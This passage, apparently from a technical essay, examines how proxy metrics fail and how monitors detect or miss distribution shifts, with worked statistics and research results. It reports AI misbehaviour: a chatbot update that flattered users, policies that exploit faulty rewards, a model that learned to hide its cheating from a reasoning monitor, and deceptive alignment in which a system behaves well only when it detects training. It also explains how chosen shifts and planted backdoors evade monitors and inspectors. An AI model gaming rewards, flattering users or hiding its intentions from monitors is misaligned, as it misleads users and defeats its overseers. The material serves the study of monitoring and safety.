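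One of several changes added a reward signal to training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before release, the company ran offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared questions in areas such as mathematics, coding and general usefulness. The results generally looked good, including those on behaviour. The company then gave the model to a small number of users, whose ratings, preferences and patterns of use suggested that they liked it. Thumbs-up ratings were thus part of both the training signal and the test, much as medical costs were in the hospital's case.

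Some expert testers, however, reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They had not been asked to look for sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process, and it relied on the good numbers over the testers' vague unease.

The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports of excessive flattery, including support for delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI was also watching early usage and user feedback, and by Sunday it knew something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about a day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a few days affected many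 conversations.

A rating given right after an answer is a poor measure of how good the advice is. Simon Willison, a software developer, told Fortune (2025) that people might make important decisions based on advice that was only meant to make them feel good. Someone who receives such advice may rate it highly and discover the harm months later, if at all.

An input monitor would have been little use here, because users presumably sent much the same messages on Saturday as on Wednesday. The outputs changed, and OpenAI could have measured that before release by giving the old and new versions the same messages. The comparison needed a score for sycophancy, because every update is meant to change the answers and would set off a general two-sample test on them.

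OpenAI later built a test for sycophancy. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports sycophancy scores, on a fixed set of messages, of 0.145 for the version of GPT-4o then in use and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In a random sample of live answers, sycophancy was 69 percent less common with GPT-5 for free users and 75 percent less common for paying ones. These figures don't cover the withdrawn update, but they show that sycophancy can be measured from a model's answers. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, argues in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now* that the company "definitely should have had tests for sycophancy". OpenAI has since also used such a score as a reward in training, which may make the score a less reliable measure.

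The inputs had also been changing, more slowly. OpenAI noted that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which was less common a year earlier. A monitor that tracked topics could have detected this change, which matters because sycophancy varies by subject. Willison (2026) quotes an Anthropic study of conversations in which people asked its model, Claude, for personal guidance. Claude was sycophantic in 9 percent of them overall, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality. More relationship questions would therefore raise the overall rate even if the model stayed the same, just as more borderline patients raised the diagnostic model's error rate. The operator would still need a measure of sycophancy to know that the change in topics was harmful.

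### Complaints, audits and gold measures

Monitoring need not be limited to inputs and proxy labels, as its defenders can fairly point out. An operator can also follow complaints, audit a sample of cases, or wait for later outcomes such as hospital admissions. Complaints helped expose the GPT-4o update within days. But these sources work because they provide information about the true goal that is independent of the proxy, so each serves as a gold measure, if sometimes a crude one. They would reveal the fault whether or not any distribution had shifted. The hospital could have compared scores with illness before it used the algorithm.

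Complaints help detect a fault only when people can see it. ChatGPT's users could see the flattery, but a patient whom the hospital never invites into a program has little reason to suspect a risk score. Human review can also do little to correct the fault. The hospital's doctors received information about patients with fairly high scores and could decide whom to enrol. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those enrolled, compared with 18.3 percent in a simulation that picked patients at random among those with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions would have raised the share to 29.2 percent.

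An audit compares cases directly with a gold measure, and it can be fairly small if the gap is large. Take the gap between 4.8 and 3.8 chronic conditions, and suppose that the count has a standard deviation of 3 among patients with similar scores. For 80 percent power at the 5 percent level, the sample-size formula used earlier for input tests gives

n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · 3² / 1² ≈ 141

patients from each group. Obermeyer and colleagues had roughly 530 yearly records of Black patients above the 97th percentile, which is plenty. A gap of a quarter of a condition would take 16 times as many patients, about 2,260 from each group, and an audit at that hospital would probably have missed it. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports an actual audit of the cost label, which used 1,024 patients, or 3 percent of the available data, with equal numbers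 from each group.

The auditor also has to compare the right groups. The algorithm did not use race, so even a complete record of its inputs would have lacked the data that revealed the problem.

Rare harms are harder to audit. OpenAI says emotional dependence on its models is hard to measure, partly because it seems to be uncommon. If one conversation in 10,000 shows it, a random audit of 1,000 conversations has a 90 percent chance of containing no example. Even for common problems, people may dispute the measure treated as the gold standard. Anthropic halved the rate of sycophancy in relationship guidance between two versions of Claude, but acknowledges that it is an open question what good guidance from an AI is and how to measure it.

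Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend getting true labels for a small subset of cases, even if there are too few to train on. For crime this may be impossible, since unreported offences never reach the records. They suggest simulating the true outcome under a range of assumptions and checking whether the choice of model depends on them. In their data on 25,918 felony arrests, leaving out the neighbourhood gave better predictions of simulated crime if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to offend again than others of the same age and arrest record, but including it was better if they were sufficiently more likely to. It was impossible to tell from the arrest data which assumption was true.

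## Shifts created by optimising the proxy

The hospital's algorithm had the wrong target from the start, and its error stayed the same because nothing about the patients changed. But when developers train a system to score well on a proxy, the training changes the behaviour that the proxy measures. A proxy that was accurate on the old behaviour can then be inaccurate on the new behaviour. Monitoring is most likely to catch a proxy failure in this case, because the failure comes with a distribution shift.

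### How training moves behaviour

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe how developers commonly train language models to give answers that people like. People first compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. The developers then fit a reward model to these choices. It gives each answer a score r, such that

probability that people prefer answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

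An answer that scores 1 point higher than another should therefore win 73 percent of comparisons. Finally, the developers adjust the language model, known as the policy, so that its answers score higher.

The reward model is a proxy for what people want, and its inputs are prompts paired with answers. Developers usually fit and validate it on answers written before the last step begins. During that step, the prompts stay much the same but the answers change. If people's opinion of any given answer stays the same, this is a pure covariate shift, as when the straight line fitted to the parabola between 0 and 1 was given inputs between 1 and 2. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia et al., 2026) describes the same mechanism, in which the reward model stays fixed while the policy changes, and the shift makes the reward model's errors worse.

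This shift also has a direction. Developers usually maximise

average reward − τ · KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

where the reference policy is the language model before this training and τ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from it. The policy that maximises this expression multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(r/τ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If τ is 1 and one answer scores 5 points more than another, the ratio of their probabilities grows by a factor of 148. It makes no difference whether the answer deserved the 5 points. Answers that the reward model overrates become more common and answers that it underrates become rarer, so its errors stop cancelling out.

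Developers can monitor this shift much more easily than a hospital can monitor a shift in its patient population. They have both policies, so they can draw as many answers as they like from each and compute the exact probability of any answer under either. They know when the shift began. They can also finish their checks before anyone relies on the new answers.

### A run in which gold and proxy scores diverged

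In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tracked both a proxy score and a gold score while training Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on medical questions. Each question came with a rubric, a list of about 30 criteria for a good answer. A cheap language model, gpt-4o-mini, graded each answer against the rubric, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria it marked as met.

Every 20 training steps, the researchers tested the policy on 1,000 other medical questions, with rubrics written by physicians. The training judge graded the answers, and so did claude-sonnet-4-6, a stronger model from another company that costs about 20 times as much to run. The stronger model's grades served as the gold score.

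Both scores rose at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the proxy score kept rising to 72 percent. The gap between them widened from 29 to 44 points. In a second run, on science questions, the gold score fell more steeply, from 67.5 percent near step 200 to about 46 percent at step 600.

Yang and colleagues draw no conclusions from the size of the gap between the two judges' scores, since one judge may be more generous than the other. But a fixed difference in generosity would not make one judge's scores fall while the other's rise. The gold judge is also a language model, however, so its errors could change as the answers change, and the researchers ran nearly every configuration only once. The answers themselves still support their interpretation. Late in training, they consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists,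 and every answer to a science question ran to the maximum length.

A shift monitor would surely have detected answers like these. But the answers had also been changing during the first 200 steps, when the gold score was rising, so a monitor that reacted to any change would have raised an alarm while the policy was improving. The gold judge's scores showed when the changes had stopped helping.

Detecting a large decline takes relatively few gold scores. Suppose that scores on individual answers have a standard deviation of 30 points. By the sample-size formula used earlier, detecting the 21.5-point fall on science questions with 80 percent power takes about 31 graded answers from each of the two checkpoints. Detecting the medical score's fall of only about 3 points would take about 1,570 from each, although grading the same questions both times would reduce the number.

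Yang and colleagues also tried to make the proxy harder to exploit by randomly leaving out some of the criteria at each training step. With about half left out, the gold score on science questions fell by 16.4 points instead of 21.5. The policy still got worse after its peak, so developers would still need to know when to stop training.

### Flagging policies by their distance from a trusted one

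In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) directly tested whether a shift in behaviour can reveal a faulty reward. They built nine misspecified rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting restrictions during a COVID epidemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game Riverraid. Some rewards gave the right considerations the wrong weights. Others replaced the goal with a related quantity or measured it in only part of the environment. They trained policies on each proxy, mostly varying the size of the network, and scored them on the true reward.

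In one traffic task, the policy controls a few of the cars where a ramp joins a highway. The true goal includes short journeys, but the proxy rewards a high average speed. Policies with small networks merged their cars and slowed the traffic slightly. Policies with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. The cars on the highway outnumbered the stopped ones and kept their speed, so the average speed rose. But the people in the stopped cars were stuck, so the average journey got longer.

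As the policies became more capable, the true reward fell for five of the nine proxies. For four of these, it fell abruptly at some network size, along with a change in behaviour that the researchers call a phase transition. Checking the correlation between the proxy and the true reward would often have given no warning, because in most of the tasks the two were positively correlated even for policies that exploited the difference between them.

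Extrapolating a trend fails to predict an abrupt change, but a detector of unusual behaviour should be able to catch one. Pan and colleagues therefore set up a benchmark called Polynomaly. The detector receives a trusted policy, which people have checked and found acceptable, and must classify another policy as acceptable or problematic without seeing its true reward. The researchers chose fairly small networks as the trusted policies. One researcher labelled the other policies by their true reward, and the team left out ambiguous cases.

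Their detectors run the unknown policy and, at regular intervals, compare its probabilities for the next action with those of the trusted policy in the same situation. One measure of the difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(P, Q) = ½ · KL(P‖M) + ½ · KL(Q‖M)

where M is the average of the two distributions. It is 0 if the policies would act identically and 0.69 if they would never choose the same action. If one policy brakes with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, it is 0.37. The Hellinger distance is a similar measure that uses the square roots of the probabilities. A policy's overall score is either the mean of these differences over the run or their range, from smallest to largest.

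The AUROCs for telling problematic policies from acceptable ones were:

| Task and fault in the reward | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Merging, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging, speed measured only near the ramp | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
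| Merging, speed instead of journey time | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| COVID, political cost left out | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

The mean Jensen–Shannon divergence did well on the bottleneck task and no better than chance on the COVID task, where the range of the Hellinger distance did best. This may be because the COVID policies differed mainly in when they tightened restrictions. Larger networks tightened them earlier, before hospitals filled up. A large difference on a few days barely affects the mean but increases the range. A developer without the true reward could not have known which score to use.

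There are also too few policies to support firm conclusions. The bottleneck task had nine problematic policies and three acceptable ones, and the detector correctly ordered 24 of the 27 pairs containing one of each. A score with no information would do at least as well about 3 percent of the time, so this result is weak evidence when researchers try several scores on five tasks.

Even a much larger benchmark would not solve one problem with the method. The trusted policy's reward is acceptable but not the highest possible, so a policy that does the job better must also behave differently from it. In the COVID task, acceptable policies were on average about as far from the trusted policy as problematic ones were.

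### Distance inside the reward model

Later researchers looked for a distance that grows when a policy exploits its reward and stays small when the policy improves. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) measures it inside a reward model called InfoRM, which turns each answer into a list of numbers. InfoRM's training objective favours information that predicts people's preferences and penalises everything else. The researchers compute the Mahalanobis distance between a new answer's numbers and those of the reference policy's answers. This measure allows for the usual spread in each direction.

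If the reference answers follow a Gaussian distribution, their squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution, which can be used to set a threshold. If each answer is represented by 100 numbers, the squared distance would average 100 and exceed 135.8 for one reference answer in 100. Miao and colleagues set the threshold at the distance that 1 percent of reference answers would exceed, flag answers beyond it, and track the share flagged during training.

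They tested the method on four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using 15 sets of prompts. The trained policy's normal answers stayed close to the reference answers, while answers that exploited the reward lay much further away. When the policy trained against a standard reward model, the share of answers flagged was low at first and then rose sharply. GPT-4, which compared the policy's answers with the reference policy's, also rated them worse late in training. Developers need a monitor that raises no alarm while a policy improves and raises one when the policy starts to exploit the reward.

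Miao and colleagues had no gold score, so they asked GPT-4 to identify exploitative answers using a list of known faults, such as excessive caution, missing the point of the question and repetition. The tests therefore don't show how the detector would respond to a new kind of exploit. The reference answers were not Gaussian enough for the chi-squared test, so the researchers first removed the most distant ones. This probably makes the reference distribution look narrower than it is and increases the number of flags.

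The result also depends on using InfoRM as the reward model. In the internal features of a standard reward model, outliers did not reliably correspond to exploitative answers. Out-of-distribution detectors depend on their features in the same way. InfoRM will miss an exploit that relies on information its training discarded as irrelevant.

Miao and colleagues also used the distance as a training penalty instead of the usual KL penalty. They tested this with Llama2-7B, using GPT-4 to compare answers from the models trained with each penalty. On prompts that test helpfulness, GPT-4 preferred the distance-penalty model's answers in 57 percent of comparisons and the KL-penalty model's in 13 percent, with the rest tied. On prompts that test harmlessness, the figures were 30 and 24 percent. The KL penalty had apparently prevented useful changes as well as harmful ones.

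Penalising the distance that a monitor measures makes the monitor part of the training target. Training then favours answers with a high reward and a small distance, including any that exploit the reward without moving far. Pan and colleagues had already warned that a detector used in this way must withstand optimisation against it. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor failed to do so. The monitor read a model's written reasoning and detected cheating on programming tasks. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the training, the model learned to keep its intentions out of the reasoning and continued to cheat.

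### Distance does not tell good changes from bad

The KL divergence from the reference policy is the most common measure of how far training has moved a language model. Wang and colleagues call it "fundamentally oblivious to the semantic direction of a policy shift", because it adds up changes in probability regardless of what they are.

Suppose that 10 percent of the reference policy's answers flatter the user and that a different 10 percent correct a mistake in the user's question. Training could raise the share of flattering answers to 50 percent and scale down all the others in proportion. The divergence would be

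0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) = 0.51

in nats, the unit that natural logarithms give. Raising the share of answers that correct mistakes to 50 percent would give exactly the same figure. A developer who saw only the divergence could not tell which had happened.

Wang and colleagues also describe evaluator stress tests, which test direction by changing the formatting and the content of an answer separately and measuring how the reward responds to each. If better formatting raises the score and worse content hardly lowers it, the policy's gains are suspect. These tests check the proxy itself, so they would be useful even if the policy had not shifted, but someone has to think of the right features to change.

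### Heavy-tailed errors

A KL penalty is a kind of shift monitor that acts continuously, since it holds the policy near the behaviour on which the reward model was accurate. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked whether this is enough to make a faulty reward safe to optimise. They write the proxy reward U as

U = V + X

where V is the true utility of an answer and X is the reward model's error. The answer to their question depends on the tails of these quantities, meaning how quickly the probability of extreme values falls. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above t falls more slowly than e^(−at) for every positive a, however small. Financial returns are a familiar example.

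Their main theorem is that if a reference policy's proxy reward is heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any target M and any positive limit ε, there is a policy with an average proxy reward above M and a KL divergence from the reference below ε. As ε shrinks to zero, the average true utility of such policies approaches a value no higher than the reference policy's, provided true utility is light-tailed. The paper's title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

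A worked case shows how this can happen. Suppose the reference policy gives a certain answer with probability 10⁻⁸, and the reward model mistakenly scores it at one million. A new policy gives this answer with probability 10⁻⁴ and otherwise behaves as before. The divergence has one term for this answer and one for all the others:

10⁻⁴ · ln(10⁻⁴ / 10⁻⁸) + (1 − 10⁻⁴) · ln((1 − 10⁻⁴) / (1 − 10⁻⁸)) ≈ 0.00092 − 0.00010 = 0.0008 nats

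The average reward rises by 10⁻⁴ times one million, or 100. In 9,999 cases out of 10,000, the policy behaves exactly as it did before, so users get almost no benefit.

The proof extends this trade to more and more extreme answers. Choose a threshold t and raise the total probability of all answers that score above t to c/t, for some constant c. The average reward then rises by about c or more. The divergence is at most about

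(c/t) · ln( 1 / old probability of scoring above t )

If the tail is heavy, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence shrinks towards zero as t increases, while the gain stays at c or more. This does not happen with a light tail. If the probability of a score above t is e^(−t), for example, the logarithm equals t and the divergence stays near c. Raising the average by 100 would then require a divergence of at least about 95 nats, more than 100,000 times as much as in the worked case.

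The earlier bound on error still applies. In the worked case, the total variation distance between the old and new policies is 0.0001, so the share of bad answers can rise by at most 0.01 percentage points. The average reward can change so much only because a single score can be enormous. The theorem therefore describes training that appears to make huge progress without making any, which endangers users only if the one answer in 10,000 is disastrous.

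Kwa and colleagues do not claim that training will usually find these policies. Many policies score highly, and the details of the training process determine which one it reaches. An answer with a probability of 10⁻⁸ appears about once in 100 million samples, so a policy that learns from its own samples might never produce it. Capping the reward eliminates the problem. If no answer could score more than 10, the rare answer would add at most about 0.001 to the average. But a cap can distort the goal where extreme outcomes are real. For example, a trading system with capped rewards would be penalised equally for all very large losses, whatever their size.

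The tails also matter if developers drop the KL penalty and instead accept any answer that scores above a threshold. If the error is independent of utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average utility of the accepted answers returns to the average for all answers as the threshold rises, because an extreme score is most likely due to an extreme error.

### Light-tailed errors

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if utility and error are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, then average utility under the best policy grows without limit as developers relax the KL penalty. Under these conditions, optimising the proxy produces real gains even though the proxy still has errors.

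For example, suppose utility and error are each normally distributed under the reference policy with a standard deviation of 1. At a divergence of 10 nats, the policy that maximises average proxy reward scores 6.3 points higher than the reference policy on proxy reward and 3.2 points higher on utility, on average. At 40 nats, both gains double. The gap between proxy and utility widens throughout, but utility keeps rising by half as much as proxy reward. A widening gap alone is therefore poor evidence that a policy has begun to do harm.

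The result requires the error to be independent of utility, not just to average zero at every level of utility. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which utility is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 for answers with a utility between −1 and 1, and is zero for all others. An answer can score 6 with a utility of 6, which is extraordinarily rare, or with a utility near 1 and an error of about 5, which is much less rare. Raising the threshold therefore selects ordinary answers with large errors. The paper gives the limit of average utility as 0, but it should be 1, because among these ordinary answers, those with a utility near 1 need the smallest errors to reach the threshold. The paper's conclusion that utility stops growing is still correct.

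Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B, to find out which case applies in practice. Starling's scores on 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model were approximately normal, and so were the Pythia model's scores on 30,000 strings of random tokens. The distribution of Starling's scores on random tokens was less clear but consistent with a light tail.

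Random samples give little information about extreme scores, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The highest-scoring sequence they found was so improbable under the Llama model that using it for 1 percent of answers would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. In the worked case, 0.0008 nats was enough to raise the average reward by 100.

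These tests are reassuring about two fairly small reward models. They do not rule out heavy tails elsewhere, since there are far too many possible sequences to search, and a light-tailed reward only suggests that its error is light-tailed. They also do not test whether the error is independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues think it probably is not. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that optimising a learned reward eventually makes answers worse, which would not happen if the error were light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues suggest that people may dislike the same features that earn undeserved reward.

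The rubric experiment supports this explanation. Its reward was the share of criteria met, which cannot exceed 100 percent, so there was no heavy tail to exploit, but the gold score still fell. The training judge gave credit for headings and placeholder lists that took the place of useful content, which directly linked the proxy's errors to poor quality.

### Staying close or checking again

A limit on divergence does give a guarantee when the gold score has a fixed range. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance between two policies is at most √(KL/2), and the average of a score between 0 and 1 cannot change by more than this distance. To guarantee that such a score falls by no more than 5 percentage points, developers would have to keep the divergence below 0.005 nats per answer, which would also prevent the score from rising by more than 5 points. In the earlier example, flattery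 and the correction of mistakes each produced a hundred times as much divergence.

Developers who want larger gains have to let the policy leave the region where they validated the reward model. They can then extend that region by collecting new human comparisons on the policy's latest answers and retraining the reward model. Huang and colleagues consider full retraining at each round too expensive. They instead feed the policy's internal states into the reward model and update only a small part of it as training proceeds. This raised the policy's win rate on a standard test of chat answers by 5.2 to 8.0 percent.

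The method needs no new labels, which limits what it can correct. For each prompt, it treats the reward model's highest-scoring answer as preferred and its lowest-scoring answer as rejected. If the reward model overrates repeated headings, the updates may strengthen the mistake. Correcting it requires a person or a stronger judge to look at the new answers, as the gold judge did every 20 steps in the rubric experiment.

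## Shifts too small or too well chosen to detect

Training against a reward can change a model's behaviour so much that almost any monitor would detect it. Other shifts do harm but leave a monitor very little evidence. They may affect only a few inputs, or change inputs in ways the monitor does not measure. Someone who knows how the monitor works can deliberately choose a shift that it is unlikely to detect.

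### Rare shifts

Suppose a fraction ε of deployment inputs comes from a new source and the rest still come from P. The chance that a batch of n inputs contains none from the new source is (1 − ε)ⁿ. Such a batch is an ordinary sample from P, so a test raises an alarm on it only as often as it raises false alarms. For any test, therefore,

chance of an alarm after the shift − chance of a false alarm ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ nε

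If ε, the fraction of inputs that have moved, is 1 in 10,000, about 90 percent of batches of 1,000 contain no moved input. A test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate will then raise an alarm on at most 14 percent of batches, even if it identifies every moved input. It does much worse if the moved inputs look ordinary. If they all fall in a region that already receives 1 percent of the traffic, even a monitor designed to watch that region would need about 8 million inputs, including about 800 moved ones, to detect the change with 80 percent power.

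Tests before release have the same weakness. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that buys a loan classifier from an outside company and checks it on a small sample of applications. This check would reveal a high overall error rate, but a sample of 1,000 would probably miss a fault that affects one application in 10,000. After release, the operator can collect larger samples, but they help only if no shifted input does serious damage in the meantime.

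### Shifts that leave the score unchanged

A monitor reduces its data to one or more scores. If a shift leaves the distribution of those scores as it was, the monitor cannot detect it with any number of inputs. Conformal test martingales, a kind of sequential monitor, show how much this can hide. They work as follows:

1. A fixed conformity function A gives each new example a score for how typical it is. An example can be an input alone or an input with its outcome.
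2. The monitor ranks the score among all the scores so far and turns the rank into a p-value between 0 and 1. A p-value of 0.03 means that about 3 percent of the scores are lower.
3. A gambler, like the one in the confidence sequences described earlier, bets that the p-values are not spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the examples are exchangeable, meaning every order is equally likely, the p-values are independent and uniformly distributed. A large fortune is unlikely in that case, so it is evidence of a shift.

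*Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) describes the shifts that this kind of monitor misses. For independent examples, these are the shifts from P to Q that leave the distribution of scores unchanged, because the p-values then stay evenly spread and no betting strategy can profit. The paper also cites a proof that a gambler who bets on the full examples instead of their ranks can never build up evidence against exchangeability, so that change would not solve the problem.

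He also shows how much of any shift is hidden. The divergence between P and Q splits into two parts:

KL(P‖Q) = KL(P_A‖Q_A) + average over scores a of KL(P_a‖Q_a)

P_A and Q_A are the distributions of the score, and P_a and Q_a are the distributions of the examples with score a. The monitor can detect only the first part of the split. The split also holds with P and Q exchanged, which is the form used in the formula for the shortest possible detection delay. For a monitor that sees only scores, that delay depends only on the first part.

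An example with two variables comes from Hallberg Szabadváry (2026), in *Conformal Blindness*. Under P, x and y are normally distributed with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and correlation 0.5, so the best forecast of y is x/2. The conformity score is the true density of y given x, which depends only on the size of the forecast error, y − x/2. The averages of x and y then change, while their spread and correlation stay the same. In nats, the divergence splits like this:

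| New averages of x and y | Total divergence | Detectable | Hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 2.67 | 0.20 | 2.47 |
| 20 and 10 | 200 | 0 | 200 |

In his simulation of the smaller shift, the gambler's fortune grew by a factor of more than 10²⁵⁵ within 10,000 examples. In the simulation of the larger shift, the fortune never grew, although the old and new examples formed two completely separate clusters.

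The larger shift doesn't harm the forecaster. The best forecast is still x/2, and prediction intervals keep their width and accuracy. But the same score can fail to reveal a harmful shift, because it doesn't depend on the sign of the error. Suppose that every outcome that would have fallen below its forecast now lands the same distance above it. Outcomes now exceed forecasts by 0.69 on average, but the scores don't change, so this monitor misses the shift even though it receives every outcome. A shop that orders stock by adding up 1,000 forecasts would fall short by about 690 units, when its total used to be off by about 27.

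Monitors that use only inputs miss more shifts. Hallberg Szabadváry trained a classifier on handwritten digits and used its confidence as the conformity score. He then replaced the digits with letters that had almost the same distribution of scores. The monitor raised no alarm, although none of the classifier's labels is correct for a letter. The theory assumes a fixed scoring rule. If the operator keeps refitting the rule to new data, the shifts that the monitor misses will change, which may make them harder to exploit.

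### A score for an expected shift

An operator who knows what shift to expect can remove the blind spot for that shift by using the likelihood ratio as the score:

A(z) = q(z) / p(z)

Among examples with the same ratio, q is a constant multiple of p, so the old and new distributions agree within each score and the hidden part is zero.

In the two-variable example, the likelihood ratio for the move to averages of 20 and 10 depends only on x, so tracking x would reveal the move almost at once. But a monitor that tracks only x would miss a rise of 5 in the average of y, which the original score would detect quickly. That rise would make forecasts too low by 5 on average. Each likelihood ratio is designed to detect a particular shift and may miss others. Hallberg Szabadváry suggests combining several, aimed at the shifts that matter most.

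### Random and chosen shifts

A monitor's blind spots matter more when someone can choose a shift to exploit them. Suppose a model represents each input by 1,000 independent features, and a monitor tracks the averages of ten of them. A shift of 3 standard deviations in a random direction puts, on average, 1 percent of its squared length into those ten features. The monitor therefore sees a shift of about 0.3 standard deviations, which it can detect with a few hundred inputs. Someone who knows which ten features the monitor tracks can choose a shift of the same total size that leaves them all unchanged.

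Fraudsters and spammers tend to change their behavior in ways the monitor misses, and training that rewards a model for a low monitor score tends to change the model's behavior in the same way. Shifts caused by a new scanner or a flu season have no such tendency.

### Detecting adversarial inputs

Adversarial inputs contain small changes chosen to fool a model. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proved that detecting these inputs is almost as hard as classifying them correctly, though many researchers had expected it to be easier.

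The detector is a classifier that can also reject an input. It withstands changes of size r to an image if it classifies the original correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within distance r. Any such detector can be turned into a classifier that withstands changes of size r/2 without rejecting anything. When the detector rejects an image, the new classifier searches all images within r/2 of it for one that the detector accepts, and uses that image's label. If the rejected image was altered by at most r/2, the search always succeeds, because the original is within r/2 and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is within r of the original, so its label is correct.

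Conversely, a classifier that withstands changes of size r/2 can be turned into a detector for changes of size r. The detector rejects an input if the classifier gives any neighbour within r/2 a different label.

These searches would take far too long with a neural network, so the theorem does not give a practical classifier. But the construction needs no extra training data, and Tramèr cites evidence that a lack of data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. A claim that a detector is highly robust should therefore be as surprising as the same claim about a classifier at half the distance.

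He applied this check to 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any known at the time. One was a method by Lee and colleagues for detecting both out-of-distribution and adversarial images. Its reported error rates implied a classifier that would be correct on at least 81 percent of CIFAR-10 images when each pixel value could change by up to 20 of 255 levels. The best known classifier was correct on 59 percent with changes of up to 10 levels. Most of the 14 groups had tested only attacks that did not adapt to the detector, and later attacks broke many of the detectors completely.

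The theorem covers only changes whose size can be measured as a distance, so it does not apply to every strange input. For small changes, it shows that a model able to reject inputs can withstand changes about twice as large as one without that option.

### Planted triggers

A planted trigger, or backdoor, is a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave on inputs chosen by whoever planted it. Goldwasser and colleagues proved two theorems about inspecting a model for backdoors.

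The first is about an inspector who can only query the model. A dishonest developer can add a trigger to any classifier so that no efficient inspector without the secret key can find even one input on which the original and altered classifiers differ. The proof assumes, as most cryptography does, that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

The second theorem applies to classifiers with one hidden layer of random weights, trained by a method called random Fourier features. If certain lattice problems are hard, as much of post-quantum cryptography assumes, even an inspector who can see all the weights and the training data has no efficient way to distinguish a classifier with a trigger from one without a trigger. The theorem does not cover networks whose weights are all trained by gradient descent.

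Unlike these inspectors, a monitor has access to the triggering input when it arrives. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies whether this helps. In the paper's game, an attacker chooses a function, receives a random input as the trigger, and alters the function so that its output changes on the trigger but on no more than a fraction ε of all inputs. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to tell which.

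The trigger comes from the same distribution as every other input, so a monitor that looks only at inputs can do no better than guess. The defender must also use the function it received. With unlimited computing power, it can train new functions on random inputs labelled by that function, and raise an alarm if most of them disagree with the received function about the input being checked. This works if ε is far below 1/d, where d is the VC dimension of the class of functions (the largest number of inputs that its members can label in every possible way). If d is 10 and ε is one in a million, each new function can learn from about 200,000 examples, which will usually include none of the altered inputs. With enough new functions, the defender is wrong at most about 0.015 percent of the time.

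Efficient defenders can do the same for classes that are easy to learn. But Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing for the class of all circuits of reasonable size. The proof assumes one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs to hide how they work.

The positive results also depend on the trigger being random, because an attacker who could choose it could too easily hide the change. The researchers use triggers as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which an AI system cooperates when it detects signs of training and behaves uncooperatively otherwise. They point out that nothing makes the trigger random in that case. However, the defender would have access to the whole training process, which might reveal what can't be seen in the finished model.

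Attackers who can only tamper with training data have less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers triggers that the model can learn only from the labels of poisoned examples. Training the model to recognise such a trigger means learning the trigger's rule, so a defender who can see the model's weights and has as many labelled examples as the attacker used can repeat the training and recover the rule. This held in experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker and defender both succeeded when the rule was learnable, and both did no better than chance when it was cryptographically hard. The defender still has to obtain examples of the trigger, which may be the hardest part if triggers are rare.

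### Secret scores and several monitors

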